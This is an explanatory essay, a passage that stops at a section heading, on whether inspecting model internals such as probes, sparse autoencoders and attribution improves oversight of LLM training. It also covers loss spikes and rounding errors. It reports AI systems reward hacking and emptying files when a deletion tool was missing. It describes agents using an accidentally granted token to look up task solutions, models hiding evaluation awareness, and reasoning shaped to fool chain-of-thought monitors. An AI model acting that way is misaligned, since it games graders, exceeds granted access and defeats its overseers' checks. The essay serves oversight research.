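# Using Model Internals to Debug Training Runs: Does Oversight Improve?

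## What engineers can inspect during training, and what oversight requires

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by giving the model text or tasks, measuring how badly it does, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have done better, and repeating this hundreds of thousands of times. Engineers can judge the model from outside by reading its answers to questions, and they can also inspect its internals, which are the weights, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, and the corrections that training applies. Engineers have long watched a few of these numbers because a failing run wastes expensive computing. More recently, some developers have begun to search internals for signs of misconduct, such as cheating on a training task. It is less clear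 that this search improves oversight, meaning that the people responsible for a model learn of a safety problem in time to act, and are able to act.

### A training run, stage by stage

Developers rarely release the records of a training run. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released them for the six models of *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest of which has 375 billion weights. These logs are a convenient guide to what engineers can inspect during training.

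Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model reads web pages, code and scientific papers, and at each token (a word or piece of a word) it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Late in the first phase of the large model's pretraining, the loss averaged 0.88, which means a typical probability of about 41 per cent for the right token. Pretraining took 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each. About every 250 steps, the system saved a checkpoint, a copy from which engineers can resume training. An automatic monitor watched for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that may require returning to an earlier checkpoint.

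Each step also produces a gradient, a vector with one number per weight that gives the change in the loss if that weight rose a little. The gradient norm is the length of this vector and shows how strongly the step would change the weights. The K2 Team capped the norm at 1.0, and the cap took effect on about 1.5 per cent of steps in the first phase.

Engineers also care about the size of weights and intermediate values, since very large numbers can destabilise a run. Modern models rescale their intermediate vectors so that the squared entries average one. A typical entry then has a size near one, but a single entry can reach √*d* if all the others are zero, where *d* is the number of entries. For the 7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model, with 4,096 entries, that maximum is 64. The team rescaled the vector in four separate groups, which lowered the maximum to 32, and found that training became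 steadier.

None of these numbers shows which behaviors the model has learned. A loss of 0.88 measures how well the model predicts text, and it would be much the same whether or not the model had picked up a tendency to deceive.

Post-training follows, and here the text itself becomes worth reading. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates worked demonstrations, under the same next-token loss. The curves are the familiar ones, but people can also inspect and filter the demonstrations. In reinforcement learning there is nothing to imitate. The model attempts a task, perhaps in a simulated computer or with a search engine, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. (Many developers fine-tune first. The K2 Team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged them, and fine-tuned last.)

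The K2 Team had the model attempt each task several times. They calculated each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the successful attempt, so if the model earned the point by a trick, it becomes more likely to use that trick again.

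Engineers can plot the reward, the length of attempts and the rate of malformed tool calls (requests to run a command or a search), but even these measures need careful interpretation. For the K2 specialist in office work, the reward used in training subtracted penalties for bad tool calls. That reward rose from 58.9 to 80.2 per cent, while the task score without penalties rose only from 69.3 to 80.3, so about half of the apparent improvement came from avoiding penalties.

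Engineers can also inspect the transcripts, which record each attempt in full, including the prompt, reasoning, tool calls and answer. A chain-of-thought monitor, which is a model or rule that checks another model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, works from these transcripts. The office-work specialist produced about 2,000 attempts per update, averaging at least 27,000 tokens each. That is more than 55 million tokens per update, so people can read only a sample.

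### Reading activations

At any checkpoint, engineers can also run chosen text through the model and record its activations. An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer for a given token. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers and vectors of 6,144 entries, so a single token such as "Dallas" yields about 375,000 numbers. The layers share a running total called the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an earlier layer can add the information that the state is Texas, and a later layer can use it to arrive at Austin.

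A probe is a small classifier, or a single direction, used to detect a concept in a model's activations. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments written by open models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90 per cent on versions trained to reason.

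Computing the simplest probe takes only subtraction. For example, a model's activations might have three entries, and two sets of prompts might differ, as nearly as possible, in only one way.

| Prompts | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| An agent recognises that it is in a test | (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 1) |
| Matching text with no such recognition | (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 2) |

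The probe is the difference of the means, *w* = (3, 0, −1). A new activation's score is its dot product with *w*, found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. The two means score 11 and 1, so a natural threshold is halfway between, at 6. An activation of (4, 5, 2) scores 3×4 + 0×5 − 1×2 = 10, so the probe classes it with the test prompts. An activation of (2, 5, 1) scores 5, so the probe classes it with the other set. The middle entry is large in both activations but doesn't affect the scores, because the two sets of prompts did not differ there on average.

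*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) lists this "mass-mean" probe beside logistic regression, which uses the same dot product but fits *w* and an offset to the examples and turns the score into a probability. More elaborate classifiers are available, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) points out that a sufficiently powerful probe may succeed through its own capacity to learn, so its success is poor evidence about the model. Even a simple probe detects correlations rather than causes, a limitation that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) stresses in its review of the field. For example, if all the test prompts in the table happened to be longer, *w* might track length.

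A probe finds only the concept its builder had in mind, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions that people interpret afterwards. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. People label these directions, called features, by looking at the texts on which they are most active. Anthropic's system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected customers in April 2026, mentions a feature that activates on phrases like "jackpot" and grew more active as the model got closer to what it was looking for. Anthropic's newer *natural language autoencoders* turn an activation into a passage of text, without the need for labels.

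Attribution estimates how much each internal component contributed to an output. Data attribution is a separate technique that looks for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the Dallas sentence with "Austin", through features for Dallas, for Texas and for state capitals. They traced this on a more readable substitute for the model, so the result was a hypothesis about the model itself. They tested it by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

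That experiment is closely related to steering, in which engineers add a vector to a model's activations to test whether the concept it represents changes behaviour. In the toy model above, one could add a multiple of *w* to every activation and see whether the model acts more like one that has detected a test. Any large enough vector will disrupt a model, so a careful experimenter also adds irrelevant vectors for comparison. Anthropic built such controls from pairs like a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

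### Performance faults and safety faults

A performance fault makes training fail, wastes computing or yields a weaker model. For instance, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early loss spikes in the training of the Mellum 2 language model to stretches of data with almost no variety, such as a single repeated token. A safety-relevant fault makes the model behave, or learn to behave, in ways its developers would not accept if they saw it. The standard example is reward hacking, where the model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. Other examples are deception and hidden evaluation awareness, where the model's activations encode a belief that it is being tested but its output does not reveal this. Its behaviour under test may then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

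Performance faults tend to worsen the training curves that engineers already watch, and engineers have a strong commercial reason to fix them. Reward hacking raises the reward, so it can look like improvement on those curves.

A single bug can be both a performance fault and a safety fault. The K2 Team ran its agents in isolated sandboxes and gave them an access token to raise their GitHub request limit. By mistake, the token also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. An agent that looks up a solution scores as well as one that works it out, which spoils the training signal and rewards the agent for using access that nobody meant to give it. The team lists the bug among its infrastructure lessons, next to problems with network addresses and disk limits.

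In a subtler case described by Anthropic, a training task required deleting files as part of a code change, but a bug had left out the file-deletion tool. Claude Mythos Preview solved the task by emptying the files instead. While it considered the idea, an SAE feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction that it represents internally as a moral one, and that it might then do the same in other situations.

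Other faults may not affect performance. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. A model graded on its reasoning could learn to write reasoning that earns higher rewards, which would weaken any monitor that depends on that reasoning. Anthropic does not know to what extent this happened. The same error had affected two earlier models.

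### What oversight requires

Finding a fault is only part of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions that a human overseer must meet: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (the overseer knows of the risk and the action), self-control (the overseer can carry out the action) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to carry it out). Probes and features can help with epistemic access but not with the other three. An engineer who sees a worrying feature is not overseeing the run if they have no authority to stop it or if a deadline makes stopping unthinkable.

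Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as monitoring together with intervention, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They focus mainly on systems already in use, such as software that reads brain scans, but they count retraining and redesign as interventions, and the definition applies easily to training. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

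These requirements lead to four questions to ask of any published case:

1. Did the internal signal detect the problem? A feature that first drew attention to a fault has done more for oversight than one that researchers consulted after users had complained.
2. Would output tests or a chain-of-thought monitor have found it anyway?
3. Did anyone identify the cause?
4. Did training or release change as a result?

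The answers are mixed in the case of the missing deletion tool. An internal signal flagged the transcript, and the cause is clear. An output test would probably have passed the episode because the solution was valid. But a monitor could have read the plan to overwrite the files in the transcript, and Anthropic reports no comparison between the internal signal and such a monitor. The company says it sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but it does not link a fix to this one.

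The hardest question is whether internal tools improve on the alternatives, because the alternatives are good. In a test on realistic reward hacks, Anthropic's monitoring of training episodes caught about 90 per cent of them often enough to raise a severe alarm. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) also describes an "elicitation confounder": if plain questioning would have revealed a behaviour, success with an internal tool proves little about the tool. The paper puts a bound on the possible gain. Let *Y* be the model's next decision, *X* the new input, *D* a record of past decisions, *V* the model's own explanation and *W* the internal tool's output. Adding *W* raises the best achievable accuracy by at most √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)), where *I* measures the information *W* carries about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* provide, so the gain is zero if *W* adds no information.

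One study trained 720 small models to follow hidden decision rules. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one. An investigating agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool that used its internals. When they were missing or false, gradient-based attribution improved the agent's predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave no reliable benefit.

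Controlled comparisons of this kind are rare. Most of the evidence is cases that developers chose to publish, often about their own models and using their own tools. Anthropic presents its flagged transcripts as a few examples out of many more, drawn from early versions of the model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their examples are successes and a biased sample, and that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such cases show that a tool can work but not how often, because nobody outside knows how many searches found nothing or how many faults the tools missed.

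Another controlled comparison is discouraging for internal tools but does not rule them out. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, implanted 14 unwelcome behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool that used no internals, which had a helper model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised average success on some of the easier models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3 per cent. Part of the problem was that the investigator often got useful evidence from a tool but failed to form the right hypothesis from it, so a better investigator might do more with the same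 evidence.

Implanted behaviours may also be a poor stand-in for faults that arise by accident. Researchers implant them through narrow fine-tuning, and results can depend heavily on how they do it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether gains measured this way carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. Both benchmarks also test finished models. Neither compares a training run with internal inspection to one without, although that experiment would tell us the most about oversight during training.

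## Diagnosing loss spikes and numerical instability

Instability is expensive, so developers measure it closely, and some publish what they find. Their records are a fair test of how much internal signals add to the loss curve.

### Scoring a spike

The loss falls during training and its ordinary fluctuations change in size, so no fixed limit can define a spike for a whole run. *K2-Horizon* instead scores each step against the run's recent history:

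*z* = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median comes from a trailing window that covers 1 per cent of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between the loss and that median. The factor 1.4826 converts MAD to the equivalent of a standard deviation when the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A few extreme steps hardly change a median, so a spike does not raise the baseline that engineers judge it against. A spike begins when the score rises above 5 and ends once the score has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

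In one example from the 375-billion-weight model, the loss reached 1.07 against a median of 0.89. Dividing the difference of 0.18 by the score of about 15 gives a denominator of about 0.012, which implies a MAD of about 0.008. With that denominator, any loss above 0.95 counts as a spike. This spike lasted one step, and training continued unaffected.

That was typical of the model's first phase of pretraining, which ran for 210,000 steps before a second phase of 240,000 on a different mix of data. Half of the first-phase episodes lasted four steps or fewer, but a few were far worse. In one, the loss began to climb at step 84,114, rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still above its baseline when that branch of the run ended, more than 400 steps after the climb began. The run resumed from step 82,001 and passed through the same steps without a spike.

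The team used the *z*-score to analyse the complete history of its runs, but monitored the live run with a simpler automatic check. Every 30 minutes, the check read the last 35 minutes of losses and looked for ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before those steps. The single-step spike to 1.07 would not have triggered a restart. A looser test, with five-step windows and limits of 0.95 and 0.99, only sent engineers a notification.

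These limits are absolute values, so engineers have to retune them whenever the normal loss shifts. By the end of the second phase, the normal loss averaged 0.98, so a floor of 0.97 would no longer have distinguished problems from routine training.

### Restarting and rolling back

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is an old remedy for loss spikes. Engineers training PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022, did this and skipped the data around the spike. Meta's published logbook for OPT-175B, a model from the same year, shows that engineers went back to checkpoints and adjusted the learning rate (the setting that scales each training step) by hand. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, describe such measures as treating the symptoms. They also recall a puzzling result from PaLM, where the spikes did not return when engineers replayed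 the same batches of data from a different checkpoint.

The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so restarting the flagship from the latest one repeated at most 8.4 billion tokens. This was usually enough, but in 40 cases, 29 of them in the first phase, the team rolled back further. Thirty-five of these rollbacks followed a spike, and the deepest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. As a result, much of the instability never reached the final model. Of the 267 spike episodes in the first phase, 184 happened on branches that the team later abandoned, although this count includes some steps more than once because some replays failed again.

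Loss spikes were especially persistent near the end of the first phase. Around step 199,555, the loss rose to about 18, some twenty times its usual level, and training restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of ten restarts from that checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed these steps safely, but new spikes occurred at about steps 199,860 and 199,900. Further instability around step 200,520 led to more than forty restarts from a single checkpoint, and the run got past it only after a rollback to step 200,000.

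The team deliberately gave the monitor no rule against resuming from the same checkpoint indefinitely. They wanted repeated failures at one step to bring the problem to an engineer, who would then choose how far back to go.

The loss measures the model's output, since it depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the text. The gradient norm is the natural internal signal to add, but it gave little early warning of spikes when the K2 Team tested it. The team modelled the chance that a spike begins at each step, given the gradient norm over the preceding steps, and controlled for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm during the last ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second, so a one-in-a-thousand risk became about two in a thousand. Values from 11 to 100 steps earlier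 added nothing measurable. The team suspects that even the late rise may be part of the spike itself, and does not treat it as a separate warning.

*K2-V2* (2025), the team's report on its previous model, which had 70 billion weights, describes a similar monitor. It required both a sustained rise and a severe peak because the team considered a spike's width more important than its height. Narrow spikes often correct themselves, but wide ones had sometimes damaged the model's performance on later tasks. The vast majority of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training, compared with 52 per cent of those in the K2-Horizon model closest to it in design, which had 32 billion weights.

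The team attributes this to the learning rate. K2-V2's learning rate fell along a cosine curve from early in the run, while all but one of the K2-Horizon models stayed at their peak rate throughout pretraining. The exception, a model with 0.9 billion weights, also had a falling rate, and 91 per cent of its spikes came in the first 40 per cent of its run. This fits the team's explanation but does not prove it, because that model was also smaller and trained on far less text.

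K2-V2 also provides a case where an internal measurement helped change the run. The original schedule lowered the learning rate to zero. Late in training, engineers saw that the parameter norm (the length of the vector of all the weights) had almost stopped changing once the rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and that the loss had stagnated too. They suspected that the steps had become too small to register in the number format, so they held the rate at that value for the rest of pretraining.

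### Logits and rounding

To find out why a run's loss spikes, engineers have to look at the quantities used to compute it. Two of these are logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into shares that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

The first kind arises in attention, the part of a layer that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A token has a query vector *q*, each earlier token has a key vector *k*, and the attention logit is *q*·*k*/√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. If the vectors grow during training, the logits grow with the product of their lengths. Logits of 2 and 1 give two tokens 73 and 27 per cent of the attention. Logits of 20 and 10 give the first token 99.995 per cent, so the second has almost no influence.

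Query-key normalisation prevents this by rescaling *q* and *k* so that their squared entries average one. Each vector then has length √*d*, so the dot product cannot exceed *d* and the logit cannot exceed √*d*. For vectors of 128 entries, that limit is about 11.3 before any learned scaling. For Kimi K2, released in 2025, Moonshot AI instead shrank the weights that produce the vectors. If the largest logit *S* in an attention head exceeds a cap *τ* of 100, the training program multiplies that head's query weights and key weights each by √(*τ*/*S*). A maximum of 400 therefore halves both sets of weights and reduces the head's logits to a quarter of their size.

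The second kind of logit comes at the end of the model, where a matrix called the output head produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 2.2 and 1.8, softmax would give them probabilities of about 60 and 40 per cent. Logits of 102.2 and 101.8 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The ordinary loss therefore does not discourage all the logits from drifting upwards together.

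PaLM's developers introduced a penalty against this drift called z-loss (unrelated to the *z*-score above). It adds *λ* log² *Z* to the loss, where *Z* is the softmax total and *λ* is usually 0.0001. In the small example, the drift raises log *Z* from about 2.7 to about 102.7 and the penalty from 0.0007 to 1.05, which is more than the flagship's loss late in its first phase.

According to Chen and colleagues, the otherwise harmless drift in the average score needs a penalty because of rounding. They trace the drift itself to Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes. For each token, the gradient pushes the correct word's score up and all the other scores down by the same total amount, so the average should stay constant. But Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of that entry's usual size. Those sizes are very different for common and rare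 words, so the pushes no longer cancel and the average moves.

In exact arithmetic, the drift would change neither the predictions nor the gradients. But training programs usually compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 64 and 128, it can only represent multiples of 0.5, so the drifted logits of 102.2 and 101.8 both round to 102, and a preference of 60 to 40 becomes a tie.

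To test this, the researchers trained models of 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered efficient for that size, and varied only the precision of the output head. Runs that stored and computed the head entirely in bfloat16 collapsed first. Runs that used the common mixture of 32-bit weights and 16-bit computation collapsed later. All five runs that used 32 bits throughout stayed stable. The researchers call these failures "time-bomb" spikes because the run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates beyond recovery.

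They also measured the rounding error directly, by recomputing the logits in 32 bits from the same activations and comparing them with the originals. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each collapse. In this setting, an internal measurement provided early warning, which the gradient norm did not do for the K2 Team. Logit size would have been a less reliable warning sign, because the logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, which never failed.

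Three remedies worked: z-loss, subtracting the average output vector after every step, and replacing Adam, for the output head alone, with a simpler optimizer that does not rescale each entry. All three kept the rounding error small. Computing the head in 32 bits is the most direct fix, but it takes the most compute because the output head is one of the largest multiplications in the model.

### Adam's lagging average

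Rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because Adam can produce spikes even on a problem with one variable. The simplest loss is ½*λθ*², a parabola with curvature *λ*. Its gradient is *λθ*, so a plain gradient step with learning rate *η* multiplies *θ* by 1 − *ηλ*. With *λ* = 1 and *η* = 0.5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. With *η* = 2.1, the factor is −1.1, so each step overshoots the minimum and ends up 10 per cent further from it on the other side. Gradient descent is stable here only while the curvature is below 2/*η*.

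Adam complicates this by adjusting its own step size. It keeps two running averages of the gradient *g*:

*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

Adam then changes the weight by −*ηm*/√*v* (ignoring small corrections), so the effective learning rate is *η*/√*v*. As training succeeds, gradients shrink, *v* shrinks after them, and the effective rate rises towards the limit. The averaging in *m* raises that limit by a factor of (1 + *β*₁)/(1 − *β*₁), which is 19 at the usual *β*₁ of 0.9. For a parabola with curvature 1, this raises the limit from 2 to 38. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Adam on this parabola at many learning rates, and the loss spiked each time *η*/√*v* reached about 38.

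Adam can respond too slowly to growing gradients. Larger gradients should raise *v*, the running average of squared gradients, and so shorten the steps, but with *β*₂ = 0.99 each new squared gradient makes up only 1 per cent of that average. In one run, the effective curvature crossed the limit at step 782, and *v* kept falling for about sixty steps although the gradients were rising. At step 845 the gradients had become large enough to make *v* rise, and the loss recovered. When the researchers set *β*₁ to 0.6 and *β*₂ to 0.5, so that *v* followed the gradient closely, the loss oscillated but did not spike.

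A real model has a different curvature in every direction, and the largest of them turns out to be a poor alarm. In a two-layer network that Bai and colleagues trained with Adam, it exceeded the limit at ten points, yet the loss spiked only seven times. The spikes came when the curvature along the gradient itself crossed the limit. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found something similar with plain gradient descent. In a small transformer, several curvatures sat 5 to 14 per cent above 2/*η* while training continued, and the curvature along the actual step was equal to 2/*η*. (Farid works at a company, Leo AI, and ran these tests on a laptop.)

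On a transformer of about 10 million weights, random variation between batches made the signal noisy. Bai and colleagues smoothed it by taking the lowest value over three neighbouring steps, and the result matched all seven spikes. But one of those steps comes after the one being measured, so the smoothed signal can confirm a spike as it starts but can't forecast it. The calculation is also demanding for models much larger than 200 million weights, so it isn't feasible for a run like K2-Horizon's.

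They suggest an easy fix, which is to lower *β*₂ so that *v* keeps up with the gradient. In a language model with 187 million weights, spikes became rarer as *β*₂ fell from its default of 0.999. Lowering *β*₂ does not always eliminate spikes, however. Every K2-Horizon model used 0.95, and the flagship still had 154 spike episodes on the path that led to its final weights.

The stability limit lends some support to the K2 Team's view of learning rates. Lowering *η* raises the limit, 2/*η*, so late spikes should become less likely as the rate falls. But Bai and colleagues prove that in the one-variable case, when *β*₂ is close enough to 1, common learning-rate decay schedules cannot keep Adam below its limit forever.

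### Settled and disputed causes

The evidence is strongest for growing logits as a cause of instability. When Chen and colleagues changed only the precision, the time of failure changed too, which is about as direct as causal evidence gets in this field. They also report that the developers of Marin, an open project to train language models, removed z-loss from their recipe as a test and saw substantially worse results. Researchers also treat attention-logit growth as a known cause, so Chen and colleagues used query-key normalisation in every run to rule it out.

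Chen and colleagues warn that these findings may not carry over fully to spikes that arise naturally in larger models. They made small models spike by raising the learning rate, to 0.1 in the precision experiment, whereas the K2-Horizon flagship's rate peaked at 0.00014. Small models tolerate higher rates, but the gap is wide. A time-bomb spike also develops slowly and the run does not recover, while most of the flagship's spikes were over within a few steps.

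Researchers disagree about what causes brief loss spikes. Bai and colleagues show that Adam spikes even on a parabola, which has constant curvature, so spikes do not require increasing curvature. They use this result to argue against an earlier view that spikes occur because the loss surface becomes more sharply curved as the loss falls. They concede that in large models the surface and the optimizer probably act together, and that nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

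The role of data is also in dispute. The Mellum 2 team traced two early spikes to repetitive text, so bad data can clearly trigger one. Chen and colleagues found that hiding as little as 0.2 per cent of tokens, those with the highest loss, suppressed visible spikes, but the model then learned less well. Skipping the offending batches only postponed the next spike. Similarly, in the K2-Horizon run, a deeper rollback got training past one bad step, but it hit another a few hundred steps later. Most likely, particular data trigger a spike in a model whose weights and running averages are already fragile.

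Normalisation, the rescaling of activations between layers, also affects stability, but no version of it guarantees a stable run. In five matched pairs of runs, Chen and colleagues greatly reduced brief spikes by letting the model learn a scale for each entry after the rescaling. The K2 Team credits its grouped version with steadier training, and the flagship, which had the most rollbacks per step, did not use it. But the 7-billion-weight model did use it and still needed 43 rollbacks, one of which discarded 22,124 steps.

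Despite this research, the K2 Team doesn't identify the cause of any individual loss spike in its flagship model's training run. It offers a hypothesis about their timing, and it finished the run by rolling back and trying again. That may be a sensible choice for performance, because rolling back takes less work than diagnosing a spike.

### When training and inference engines disagree

Reinforcement learning adds a source of instability that pretraining lacks. Developers usually use an inference engine to generate attempts and a separate training engine to learn from them. Although both engines load the same weights, they assign different probabilities to the same token. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) attributes the mismatch to differences in the order in which the engines add numbers, lower precision in the inference engine's stored values, and differences in when the engines round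 intermediate results. The order of addition matters because each sum is rounded. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

When the Chinese company MiniMax trained its model M1, this disagreement stopped learning. The reward did not grow, and the two engines' probabilities for the same tokens differed noticeably. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), engineers compared the engines layer by layer and found the main source of error in the output head, where some activations were very large. After they raised the head's precision to 32 bits, the probabilities matched closely again and the reward began to rise. The same fix to the same part of the model had worked in Chen and colleagues' pretraining experiments. This is the clearest case in this section of internals providing information that outputs could not, because engineers could detect the problem from the stalled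 reward and mismatched probabilities but needed the activations to locate it.

Averages can hide a mismatch between the training and inference engines. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the mean difference in token probabilities within a batch is small, but the largest can reach 1.0, which means one engine assigns a token a probability of about 1 and the other about 0. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a multimodal model, reports that one or a few tokens with large mismatches often triggered a collapse. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and only 0.01 in the training engine, while the other tokens in the same text differed by about 0.001. The gradient norm surged alongside these mismatches. The model's developers built a filter to detect these tokens and keep the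 affected data out of training.

A gentler correction is to multiply each token's update by *p*/*q*, where *q* is the token's probability under the engine that generated it and *p* is its probability under the engine that trains on it. The LongCat-Next token would get a weight of 0.01/0.4, or one fortieth. The K2 Team used this ratio and capped it at 2 so that no token could dominate an update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the ratio corrects for the choice of the next token but not for the text before it, which the other engine might have been unlikely to write. Correcting for the whole text would mean multiplying the ratios together, which compounds small errors. If all 27,000 tokens of an attempt had a ratio of 1.001, the product would be about 500 billion. In practice, errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but the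 risk of compounding is why developers prefer to reduce the mismatch itself.

One way to do that is to change the number format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) replaced bfloat16 with FP16, which also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. This brought the engines' probabilities much closer together. Changing the format does not help with the other common source of disagreement, generating with weights from several updates ago. The K2 Team allowed a lag of up to five updates. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the numerical part of the mismatch stays roughly constant during training, while the part due to old weights changes with every update. If the mismatch grows, old weights are therefore a more likely cause than numerical error.

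### What an overseer can learn from stability

These diagnostics measure whether optimisation is working, not what the model is learning to do. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that fools the grader is reinforced as strongly as one that solves the task if both earn the same score. Logits, curvature and rounding errors can stay within their normal ranges in both cases, so a run can look stable while the model is learning to cheat.

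Performance can even drop without a loss spike. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no corresponding spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. The team noticed the drop because it was running ordinary output tests. There is little reason to expect a change in the model's honesty to show up more clearly in the loss than a change in its arithmetic.

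No stability alarm in the cases above led engineers to a safety problem. The K2 Team found reward hacking in its finished flagship by having another model read transcripts, and the access token that opened the team's private repositories would not have shown up as a numerical fault either. An alarm could still help by accident. If a model suddenly discovered an exploit, its reward and gradient norm might jump, and an engineer who read the transcripts from that step might see why. But someone would have to choose to read them, and engineers usually respond to a jump by restarting the run.

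The tools built to keep training stable are more useful to an overseer than the measurements they produce. Frequent checkpoints let an overseer undo what a model has learned, and the milestone copies that the K2 Team keeps, usually one every 5,000 steps, would let someone test when a behaviour first appeared. The team also had a monitor that could stop the run, numerical limits that engineers had set in advance, and a person who decided what to do when automatic restarts failed. These controls provide causal power, one of the earlier conditions for oversight. An overseer concerned with misconduct could use the same controls, but would need a different signal to trigger them.

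## Scanning reinforcement-learning transcripts with probes and features

An overseer might be able to detect misconduct from a model's activations, but not from its loss or gradients. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's activations on transcripts from its reinforcement learning for concepts such as deception, then read the transcripts where those concepts were most active. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains the method and presents three of the transcripts it found.

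### From a list of concepts to a flagged transcript

Anthropic used an SAE to read concepts from activations. It trained the SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a single snapshot from post-training. It then listed concepts to look for, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

An automated pipeline matched these concepts to SAE features using contrasting pairs of text. A pair for deception might be two accounts of a failed software test, one in which the agent reports the failure and one in which it hides it. A feature that is consistently more active on the second account in such pairs is a candidate for the deception list. Anthropic also added features that its researchers had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

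Engineers sampled transcripts at intervals during post-training and recorded each feature's maximum value in each one. The maximum is a sensible choice because misconduct can be brief. If a feature reaches 8 on 20 tokens of a 27,000-token attempt and stays at zero elsewhere, its average is about 0.006, which is easy to overlook. However, one odd token can get an otherwise unremarkable transcript flagged.

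A value of 8 means little by itself, because one feature may often reach 20 and another may never pass 2. Anthropic therefore compared each transcript's maximum value for a feature with the maxima in a reference collection of transcripts, called a calibration set, and flagged the transcript if its maximum was in the 99th percentile. With 1,000 reference transcripts, the threshold for a feature would be just below its ten highest maxima.

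Many transcripts pass such a threshold for harmless reasons. A deception feature can be active because the model is reading a news story about fraud or writing lines for a character who lies. A pipeline built on Claude clustered the flagged transcripts, removed the harmless clusters and filtered the rest for worrying behaviour. People then read the most worrying clusters. The scan therefore relies on a second language model to select what people read, and a mistake at that stage can hide a fault that the features caught.

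### Three episodes from Mythos Preview
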